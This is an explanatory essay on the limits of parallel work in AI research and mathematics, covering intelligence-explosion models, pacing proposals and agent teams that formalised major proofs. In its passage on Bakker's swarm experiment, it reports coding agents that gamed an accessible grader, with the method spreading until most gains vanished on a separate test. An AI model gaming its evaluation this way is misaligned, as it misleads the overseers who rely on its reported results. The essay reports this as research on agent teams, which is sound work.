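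Asking the model for plans that differed from one another didn't help. On the easiest questions, generating a plan several times with the same instructions solved more problems and was faster and cheaper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model added unnecessary steps just to make its plans different. Real variety probably requires a model that knows several good methods, or several models.

The researchers also tried letting all three teams finish and having GPT-4o read their records and choose an answer. This solved about three more of the 53 easiest questions, five more of the 86 medium ones and one more of the 26 hardest, for 2.5 to 3.4 times the cost. A perfect judge would have solved more, because GPT-4o sometimes passed over a correct answer that one of the teams had found. Imperfect checking again limited the gains, even though the questions had short factual answers that ought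 to be fairly easy to check. Newer models may judge better.

### Computations that seem to be sequential by nature

Whether some work can't be parallelized is a question that can be stated precisely in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems need. Adding up a million numbers is an example of a problem that divides well. One processor needs 999,999 additions, but half a million processors can add the numbers in pairs, keep pairing the results, and finish in 20 rounds.

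The class P contains the problems that one computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve much faster, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the size. Every problem in NC is also in P. A problem in P is P-complete if its being in NC would mean that every problem in P is in NC. One example is finding the output of a network of logic gates from its inputs, where each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it. Most complexity theorists believe that no P-complete problem is in NC, though nobody has proved it.

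Even if they are right, a P-complete problem may benefit from a great many processors. Gaussian elimination is the school method for solving simultaneous equations, and predicting the choices its standard computer version makes along the way is P-complete. Yet each stage contains a huge amount of arithmetic that can be divided among processors, and the best-known ranking of supercomputers measures how fast they run this method, often on millions of cores. Other methods of solving the same equations are in NC.

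Small changes to the goal can also remove the difficulty. Suppose an organiser goes down a list of potential guests and invites each person who hasn't quarrelled with anyone already invited. Working out whom this procedure invites is P-complete. But if the organiser would accept any group without quarrels to which nobody else could be added, there are fast parallel methods for finding one. Similarly, some planning problems are P-complete if the answer has to be optimal but are in NC if it only has to come within 1% of the optimum.

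The million-move Hanoi relay, for example, ran in sequence because each instance needed the position that the previous one produced. However, a short calculation gives the position after any number of moves, so a thousand teams could have started at different points and worked simultaneously. Meyerson and colleagues relied on the same fact when they measured error rates, giving the model thousands of moves from all over the puzzle at once.

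A proof that a computation is sequential rarely establishes how long a real project must take. The proof covers one precisely stated problem, usually in its worst cases, while the people running a project can often choose another method or accept a different result. Such a proof is also hard to apply to work like designing an experiment, which nobody has stated as a mathematical problem.

The theory is most informative about tasks chosen because they are hard to divide. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed locking a message so that nobody could open it until a set amount of time had passed. To open it, a computer squares a number, divides the result by a very large number n, and keeps the remainder, then repeats the process on that remainder trillions of times. Each squaring needs the previous remainder. Repeated squaring isn't known to be P-complete, but cryptographers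 assume there is no shortcut for anyone who doesn't know the prime factors of n.

Rivest published a puzzle of this kind in 1999, with about 80 trillion squarings, and expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running one core of an ordinary processor for about three and a half years. A thousand such computers would hardly have helped him. Another group, using faster, specialised hardware, was on course to finish in about two months. Anyone who knew the prime factors of n could have skipped nearly all the squarings, as Rivest did when he made the puzzle. A large team of copies would therefore do better to search for a leaked record of the factors than to try to divide the squarings among themselves.

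## AI research: how progress rises with the number of automated researchers

Rivest designed his puzzle so that nobody could divide it. Some AI research, by contrast, divides easily, but nobody can draw the field's whole dependency graph in advance. Economists who study research usually ask instead how much faster a field advances when more people work on it at the same time. For AI, the answer affects how quickly models that do research could improve their successors.

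### Progress as a power of the number of researchers

Many models of this process use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of technology = c × N^λ / A^β

Here N is the number of researchers working at once, A is the level of technology, and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because people who work at the same time repeat some of each other's work, an effect they call "stepping on toes".

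With λ at 0.75, ten times as many researchers make progress 5.6 times as fast, and a thousand times as many make progress 178 times as fast. The last row of the table gives Amdahl's law for comparison.

| Rule | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| λ = 0.75 | 5.6 | 178 | 31,600 |
| λ = 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Amdahl's law, 1% serial | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

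For a small team, the power law with λ at 0.75 predicts a smaller speedup than this version of Amdahl's law. For a million workers, it predicts a speedup about 300 times as large, because it has no ceiling.

λ is hard to estimate from history. If a field has advanced at a steady rate while its workforce grew, N^λ and A^β must have risen in proportion, so λ times the growth rate of N equals β times the growth rate of A. The record therefore gives only the ratio λ/β. If technology grew 1.5 times as fast as the workforce, a λ of 0.75 with a β of 0.5 fits the data, but so does a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.2. Telling them apart requires a sudden change in the number of researchers, which is rare, so forecasters usually choose λ partly by judgement.

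Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and algorithms that are twice as good let the developer run twice as many copies. N then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes c × A^(λ − β). In this case, the ratio of λ to β is enough to determine whether progress accelerates. If λ is larger than β, each advance makes the next one come sooner. This is the usual argument for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes from the evidence on past progress that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

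How much a developer gains by going from a thousand human researchers to a million copies depends on λ itself, so the ratio doesn't show it. Some evidence about λ for AI agents comes from Toby Ord's analysis *Swarm Scaling*, quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Ord found that a team with ten times as many agents does as well as a single agent with 3 to 5 times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. In one comparison, a team of four needed twice as many tokens in total as one agent for the same performance. Each of the four used half as many tokens as the lone agent, so the team could work twice as fast, which gives a λ of 0.5.

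Ord had hoped for a lower value, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. But his figures describe teams working on one task, and a whole research field may behave differently. A growing profession may have to hire less able people, whereas AI copies are all equally able. However, people disagree with each other more usefully than copies do.

### A ceiling on how much research effort a field can use

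With λ at 0.75, the formula implies that 56,000 times as many researchers could do ten years of research in a day. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this can't be right in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its output within ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line might let them run many tests at once, but someone has to develop it first.

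Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. The term also covers ways of organising work, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. In his model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of two quantities: the research effort available, R, and the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb, P. In the notation above, this gives:

growth rate of technology = c × min(R, P)^λ / A^β

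This is the standard model when R is smaller than P, but when R is larger, extra copies contribute nothing until P improves. He thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, few fields have reached the ceiling, and history contains little evidence about where it is.

He distinguishes three cases for what happens after AI takes over research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

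Suppose, for example, that λ is 0.75, β is 0.5, and R doubles whenever algorithms become twice as good. Because ideas get harder to find, steady growth then requires 1.59 times as much effective research at each doubling, so growth speeds up only if P rises by more than that factor.

| Growth in P each time algorithms double in quality | Growth rate after ten doublings, relative to the start |
|---|---|
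| 2 times | 5.7 times |
| 1.74 times | 2 times |
| 1.59 times | unchanged |
| 1.41 times | 0.4 times |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases, and progress slows in the fourth. If algorithms initially improved at a rate that would double their quality in a year, the formula would reach infinity in just under six years in the first row and about fourteen in the second. Physical limits would end either explosion long before then, but the second would leave much more time to react. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured how fast P grows in AI research.

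Trammell doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. He expects a large one-time rise in the number of researchers a project can use when machines replace people, because new copies can start with everything an earlier one knew and can share code and experiment logs immediately. Automation could also speed up research because each copy could become a better judge of which experiments are worth running, and copies wouldn't leave to found competing companies. At present copies think too much alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers might eventually train copies to think more differently from each other than human colleagues do.

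The factory example strongly suggests that AI research can productively use only so many copies, but it doesn't show how many. If the limit is a billion, the standard model will be accurate enough for years, but if it is ten thousand, the model could fail soon after automation begins.

### Which steps of AI research have to wait

Even with many more chips, a developer could not avoid working in sequence by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, which is more than anyone could store. Researchers therefore have to use the results of some experiments to choose others, and each experiment takes time. Trammell calls this the serial depth of experiments.

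A training run is itself a long chain. The model processes a batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly, and the next batch has to wait for the adjusted model. More chips allow larger batches, which make each adjustment more accurate, so training needs fewer of them. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that this relation is roughly:

number of adjustments = S × (1 + B_crit/B)

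B is the batch size, S is the minimum number of adjustments the run needs, and B_crit is the batch size beyond which larger batches bring little benefit. Suppose S is 50,000 and each adjustment takes 30 seconds. With batches of size B_crit, the run needs 100,000 adjustments and takes 35 days. Batches ten times as large shorten the run to 19 days but use 5.5 times as much computation. Even with unlimited chips, the run would take 17 days. Only faster chips or a better training method could shorten it further, and more AI copies would help only if they found such a method.

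Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, involves a longer wait at each step. If a task takes an agent eight hours, 200 rounds in strict sequence would take 67 days, however many attempts the developer runs in each round. Developers can shorten this by starting new attempts before the latest adjustment is ready. This is a form of speculation, and its drawback is that the training then uses attempts from a slightly outdated model.

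The stages also depend on one another. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Testers can't evaluate the final model until its training is finished. Researchers try most ideas on small models to save time, but some improvements disappear on a large model, and researchers can only find this out by doing a larger run.

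A simple calculation shows why the number of rounds matters so much. Suppose each experiment tries one change to a training recipe, and the changes' effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. After each round, the researchers keep the best change and build on it.

| Schedule for 1,000 experiments | Expected total improvement, in units |
|---|---|
| 1 round of 1,000 | 3.2 |
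| 10 rounds of 100 | 25 |
| 100 rounds of 10 | 154 |

A million experiments in a single round would bring the gain to only 4.9 units. The calculation also gives reason to doubt that λ is constant, since going from 10 to 100 experiments per round raises the gain by 63%, but going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 29%.

The calculation is too pessimistic when changes can be combined. For example, researchers might find a better data mixture and a better way of adjusting the parameters in the same week, then use both. If all the helpful changes among the 1,000 could be added together without interfering, one round would improve the recipe by about 400 units instead of 3.2. How well AI research can be done in parallel therefore depends heavily on how often improvements combine, which depends more on the nature of machine learning than on the agents.

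*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates teams of agents on dependency graphs meant to resemble the search for a good way to pretrain a model. Each step after the first is a variation on an earlier one, and later steps in a chain usually take longer. Chai scores each team by the share of steps it finishes and by the value of the best step it finds. These scores can diverge because a team may try far more variants without finding a much better one.

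Computing power also limits progress. Copies that do research run on the same sort of chips as the experiments they propose, so a developer with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running more copies and running more experiments. A million copies sharing a thousand experiments a week can spend much longer choosing and analyzing each one. That should help, but probably much less than running a million experiments would.

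### What OpenAI's records show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, until June, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person worked. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used over $7,000. According to an OpenAI article on how agents are changing work, the research department's median use in June was 56 times its November 2025 level.

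Research output has grown much less than agent use. Experiments per active experimenter did reach a record in August. But Naam (2026) calculates in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If experiments followed a power law in tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the tokens would add only 7% more experiments.

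That exponent is a poor estimate of λ because agents ran very little at the start. If their running time rose in proportion to tokens and ended at 3.1 agent-days per human day, it began at about one-fortieth of an agent-day per human day. The total work done by humans and agents would then have grown about fourfold rather than 124-fold, and the exponent would be about a third. This estimate still treats an hour of agent time as equal to an hour of a person's time. The available computing power also grew, which probably accounts for some of the extra experiments, so the calculation may overstate the agents' contribution. But experiments may also have become larger or better chosen, and counting them would miss both changes.

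The agents' abilities are uneven. According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, their unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote.

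In Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If every task is essential and agents do half of the work ten times as fast, the research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also expects computing power to matter more as other limits ease.

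Some bottlenecks have already eased. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them because agents were good at this kind of troubleshooting. Waiting two days for help with a failed run adds two days to the critical path, and an agent that answers immediately removes that delay. This could speed up research more than spending the same amount of agent time on extra code.

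### Faster answers or harder problems

Naam uses the figures on tokens and experiments as part of his argument that adding agents to a large team mainly increases speed. He holds that more agents solve many problems sooner, but that their ability to solve harder problems grows very slowly with their number and may stop growing. In two charts, he compares the measured gains from experiments with those assumed by models of an intelligence explosion, scaling each curve so that its gain from one to ten agents equals one unit. The measured gains are far smaller than the assumed gains at a hundred agents, and several orders of magnitude smaller at a billion.

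The gap at a billion researchers depends almost entirely on extrapolation. A curve that fits teams of up to a hundred may not fit teams ten million times as large, especially if developers reorganise them as they grow. Naam accepts that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change. He thinks better ways of dividing problems among agents could change the returns, though how far problems can be divided may depend on the structure of machine learning.

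Ord's λ of 0.5 to 0.7 is compatible with Naam's result, although it looks much more favourable to large teams. Ord asks how many tokens a single agent would need to match a team, while Naam asks how much harder a problem the team can solve. If a tenfold increase in tokens lets one agent solve only slightly harder problems, a team equivalent to one agent with 3 to 5 times as many tokens will also solve only slightly harder ones, though it will reach the answer sooner.

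The right measure for a forecast depends on what AI research needs next. If progress over the next few years mostly requires improvements that current models could find with enough time, speed is the right measure, and a developer with many copies could find them quickly. If it requires ideas that no current model would reach, a million copies could all fail at the same point. A faster search might still produce better models that get past that point, so speed alone could eventually help solve harder problems. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog Noahpinion, doubts that the limits of teams matter much while the models are improving so steadily.

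Naam's earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but a graph that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later released is evidence that there was some. The graph shows pretraining loss, which measures how badly models predict text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes remarkable acceleration in the graph over the past year or so. The graph alone doesn't show whether automated research caused this. Larger training runs would also lower the loss, and they depend more on money and chips than on the number of AI copies.

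### What a six-week training delay would cost

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If AI progress were one chain of training runs, the delay might postpone everything afterwards by six weeks.

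The main reason is that staff and agents can keep testing ideas on smaller models and working on reinforcement learning during the delay, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. The run's room for delay is called slack in the critical path method.

OpenAI's experience in August shows how easily a developer can shift its computing power. After signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted where researchers could run it. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall, and total use barely changed. This suggests that blocking one kind of run leaves most of the chips busy, though the substitute work may have been less valuable, since researchers had presumably preferred the Astra experiments.

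Restrictions that apply again and again have larger effects in the same group's estimates:

| Restriction | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Each new model waits 14 days before helping with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| Each new model waits 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

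*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It estimates that a 14-day wait would cause a 37-day delay, and a 60-day wait a 126-day delay. The delay can exceed the wait because the wait applies to each new generation of models. Even the 60-day wait adds only about four months because researchers can keep working with the best model already available, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

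Limiting computing power would affect far more of the research at once. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers move chips from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

Larsen and Dean also published their estimate through the AI Futures Project, so the agreement among these figures is not independent confirmation. The models may also understate how much delaying a particular step slows progress. Trammell writes that forecasters have so far left parallelization technology out of their models. In a model with no limit on parallel work, more effort elsewhere can make up for a late step. In real research, some researchers may run out of useful work until the large run finishes.

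The estimate would also change as automation advances. Today, much of the time between one model and the next goes to people choosing experiments, writing code and repairing failures. If thousands of AI copies cut that work from months to days, the training run would make up more of the critical path, and a six-week delay to the run could delay the next model by nearly six weeks.

### Experiments that could measure the ceiling

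Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined research problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model, more efficient. Research slows both because people working at the same time get in each other's way and because later improvements are harder to find. The period has to be fixed because a group that works for longer runs into the second problem as well as the first. Comparing groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents over the same week would come closer to isolating the effect of working at the same time, although the largest group would also use up the easy improvements sooner. The experimenters could then improve the software that coordinates the agents and see whether this changes the point at which extra agents stop helping.

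The paper behind his article proposes a second test that needs no new agents. Programmers compete to train NanoGPT as fast as possible, and the record of their improvements is public. Researchers could remove earlier improvements from the finished program and check whether later ones still work. If most do, different people could have found them at the same time. If many later improvements help only alongside earlier ones, the sequence was probably necessary.

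*Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely* (Bakker, 2026) reports an experiment close to Trammell's first, but with a constant number of agents. In each run, 32 coding agents worked on a hard optimisation problem. Bakker varied how many of the others' programs and scores each agent could see, with three or four runs per condition. When every agent could see everything, they copied the best program available, and more than half were soon working on variants of one program. They reached that point about twice as quickly as when each agent could see only three or six others. The program was only slightly ahead at the time, so small early differences probably determined which program the agents settled on.

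Copying also spread a kind of cheating. Once one agent found a way to raise its score on the grader it could access, nearly all the others adopted the method, and over 90% of the late gains disappeared on a separate test. This happened in all four runs with full visibility, but limited visibility stopped the method from spreading in 12 of 13 runs. After the fully visible groups had stalled, groups with limited visibility improved 5 to 16 times as much on the separate test. When Bakker prevented the cheating, agents with full visibility still converged early, so copying was a problem even without cheating.

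The result comes from only a few runs, but it supports Trammell's view that the ceiling depends on how a team works. The same 32 agents kept making progress under one arrangement and stalled under another. Trammell also expects automated researchers to benefit from sharing every log and result immediately, but this can leave a large group with only one idea to work on.

Groups of 32 agents are still too small to show the limits of using thousands of copies, and larger tests are expensive. Each agent in Bakker's runs wrote about a million tokens, so one run with 10,000 agents would produce about 10 billion. On a problem like NanoGPT, every agent would also need chips to test its ideas. If a shortage of chips held the agents back first, the experiment would measure that shortage instead of the limits of working in parallel.

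## Mathematics and theoretical research: work that was divided and work that may need years in sequence

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argued that some research takes many years and that adding researchers can't shorten it. His examples were Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. He found it hard to see how anyone could get such results unless one researcher withdrew for several years to rework the basic concepts. If he is right, adding AI copies to such research would do little, however well they coordinate.

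### Soares's toy model

Soares was answering AI researchers who accept that their work makes AI more capable but think it helps safety even more. In his hypothetical example, making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four 25-year chunks, and nobody can finish a chunk any faster.

This project has 1,000 person-years of work and a critical path of 25 years. Forty people can finish it in 25 years, and adding more people would not make it faster. Four of them take one chunk each, while the other 36 each do five of the shorter pieces in turn.

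If advanced AI is 26 years off, people who start all four chunks now will finish a year before it arrives. Suppose some project gets all 900 divisible years done but also brings advanced AI forward by two years, to year 24. The researchers will then fail despite having completed 996 of the 1,000 person-years, because each of the four long chunks will still need another year.

The loss makes the project miss its deadline because Soares put the deadline just after the chunks finish. If AI were 40 years off, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 20 years off, the researchers would fail anyway. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, losing two years raises the chance of missing the deadline by five percentage points. The conclusion also depends on having enough researchers. Twenty people would need at least 50 years for the whole project, and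 then finishing the divisible work sooner would help a great deal.

Soares expects some safety research to divide well, such as observing how current AI systems behave, which many people can do at the same time. He expects the work of developing a theory of how minds pursue goals to divide badly. Fields often grow up around a slightly wrong framework, he argues, and replacing it may take a new generation that knows the framework well but is young enough to look for another. He thought even 25 years would be fast for a field that needs three such rounds, and that becoming large and important wouldn't let it finish them in five.

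### Researchers who don't "stack"

Soares also observed that the leading safety researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would not finish in about a quarter of the time. Each new person with a promising idea tended to start a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. Assistants and like-minded partners might double a researcher's speed. Soares had tried several ways of getting people who could lead research to work in the same direction, and none had worked. In terms of the parallelization penalty, λ for this work would be close to zero. If every line of research would succeed but each takes 30 years, the answer arrives 30 years after the first person started, however many others join.

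Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, doubted that safety research is harder to parallelize than other AI research. The toy model puts serial chunks only on the safety side. If building advanced AI also depends on a long chain of insights, then doing much of the work that makes AI more capable earlier would hardly change when advanced AI arrives. Only work on the critical path would shorten the time that Soares wants to protect.

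Another reply is that researchers who can't speed up one line of research by joining it can still pursue different lines. Soares accepts that some lines are shorter than others, so adding people should help a little. It could help a lot if the lengths vary widely. Suppose each line is equally likely to take any length of time between 10 and 50 years. On average, a single line takes 30 years, the shortest of four takes 18, and the shortest of a hundred takes a little over 10. Numbers also help if most lines lead nowhere. When each has a 1% chance of working, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance that at least one does. But both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, and copies of one model would probably choose similar lines.

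The most important reply for AI is that 25 years of human thought need not take 25 calendar years. A system that thinks 20 times as fast as a person would finish a 25-year chunk in 15 months. Suppose that in the toy model such a system becomes available in year 22, two years before dangerous AI arrives. People would still have three years of work left on each chunk, and four copies of the system would finish that work in about eight weeks.

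However, this works only if an AI system can do the deepest safety research before any AI system is dangerous, and if people can trust its results. Soares expected at most a few years between early human-level AI and the deadline, which would be plenty at 20 times human speed. But the speed doesn't help if researchers need a solution to the safety problem before they can trust the system that is supposed to solve it.

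### How agents divided the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematics gives some evidence about how well hard theoretical work divides. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it in the programming language Lean so that a computer could check every step. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, held a five-year grant to do the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

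Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In outline, a counterexample would produce an unusual curve. Wiles's argument starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetrical kind of function. A theorem by Barry Mazur shows that the curve meets a condition needed for the last step. An argument by Ken Ribet then turns the modular form into a simpler one that can't exist, so there is no counterexample.

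A reader has to follow these steps in order, but the agents could work on all of them at once, because a proof that uses an earlier result needs only the exact statement of that result. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that made this practical. The platform stores every statement separately from its proofs. An agent can prove a hard theorem by assuming several simpler statements that nobody has proved yet, and other agents then prove those or break them down further. A shared graph shows which statements are still open.

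| Time | What the agents had proved |
|---|---|
| Day 2 | About 2,100 theorems, including one case of Mazur's theorem |
| Day 5 | The part of Mazur's theorem that the proof needs |
| Day 8 | The central step of Ribet's argument |
| Day 11, 11:05 am | The part of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem that the proof needs |
| Day 11, 10 pm | The rest of Wiles's and Ribet's arguments, and Fermat's Last Theorem |

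Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on day 9, all sixteen steps of one part were in place but still needed a single foundational result. When Lean accepted the last open statement on day 11, everything that depended on it was complete within seconds, because other agents had already written the later proofs.

Writing a proof that relies on an unproved statement is a form of speculation, because the statement may be false. Agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone worked on them, which caught several false ones early. On the last day, one lemma passed its first review, but another agent then found a counterexample by working out a case that the reviewer had only argued about. At 10:10 am on day 9, an agent found a false statement. The agents corrected it and finished the whole branch that contained it by 12:54 pm. A false statement near the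 top of the graph could have wasted far more work, but the agents were following a published proof, so most of the important statements were known to be true.

The agents were bad at predicting how long the difficult parts would take. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for Mazur's theorem, and they finished the part they needed that evening. On day 10 they solved a problem in two hours and sixteen minutes that another agent had expected to take weeks, mainly because an earlier proof already contained most of the difficult mathematics. These were the agents' own estimates, so they are weak evidence of how long a person would have needed. But the day 10 problem shows that a step can seem to need a long stretch of sequential work until someone notices that most of it is already done.

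How the agents organised their work mattered too. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from a laboratory at Columbia University, reports that the agents also duplicated each other's work in the failed attempts before they had the platform. Chen and colleagues write that in other large projects all changes had to pass through a single queue, because changing one file forces Lean to recheck every file that depends on it. Keeping statements and proofs in separate files removes most of that wait.

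### How far the finite simple groups divided

Two months later, Axiom Math formalized a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the ones from which all other finite groups are built. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. That is 3.3 times as much code as the Fermat project produced, in 2.2 times as many days.

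Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof, and that the finished work has 100 milestones. The published proof therefore supplied much of the dependency graph before the agents began, whereas a new research project starts without such a graph.

The published proof was wrong in places, and Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems, the largest in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem is true although its proof was wrong. The project found another route to the theorem and proved one new result in group theory. Later results use only the theorem's statement, so they could stay as they were. If the theorem had been false, the agents might have had to redo a large part of the classification.

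A separate project, *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), spent about seven months formalizing several parts of the classification and measured how serial some of this mathematics is. One of the main theorems rests on 30,298 definitions and theorems written for the project. Half of them have at most two layers of other project results beneath them, but the longest chain of dependencies has 458 links. In one stretch of 19 layers, each layer has a single item, which depends on the one below. If every item took equally long and had to wait for everything it uses, no number of agents could finish more than about 66 times as fast as one.

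Fixing the statements in advance removes many of those waits, because agents can then prove theorems in any order. Nie and colleagues tried this on one theorem, with all definitions and statements supplied. Up to ten agents working at once took 12.3 hours, while agents working one after another took 51.4 hours. The parallel run was 4.2 times as fast and used 46% more tokens. One agent in that run may have worked for as long as 7.6 hours, so more agents would not have helped much unless the work was divided more finely.

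Having one agent continue also saved time. In another test, Nie and colleagues had agents prove the theorems of one section in order. A single session that kept its earlier work in view took 17.3 hours, and 21 fresh sessions took 23.6 hours. Each fresh session had to work out the notation and background again. Many short-lived instances could replace one long-running agent here, but they took about a third longer.

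An automatic checker such as Lean makes dividing the work much easier because nobody has to trust the agent that wrote a proof. Lean rejects bad proofs, so they can't spread errors to the results that use them. But Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what the mathematician intended. When Nie and colleagues tested how well agents translated ten definitions and theorems into Lean, six translations were right without review and all ten with the best reviewing method. On Chen and colleagues' platform, people check the main theorem, its definitions and its milestones. They can leave the thousands of smaller statements to the agents, since those matter only if they help to prove the ones that people have checked.

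The Next Web reports that Buzzard thinks the Fermat result shows what formalization can now do but nothing new about mathematics. The result is also weak evidence against Soares, whose claim is about the years before anyone has a proof to follow. Wiles spent a year trying to repair a gap in his first version before he realised that an approach he had discarded would work, and the Claude agents started from the repaired proof.

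### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down had been an open question for about 90 years. The proof shows that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits a group of 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

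OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. The official problem has four versions, two of which would show that flows stay smooth and two that they can break down. OpenAI suggested the smooth versions to some groups and the breakdown versions to others, so that no group had to wait to learn which answer was right. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas, and gave them to other groups, including the one that found the proof.

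Some of the work happened in sequence. OpenAI had also set its agents an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. The final proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. If work on the Euler problem began at the same time, the final proof came about 38 hours after the Euler solution. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean.

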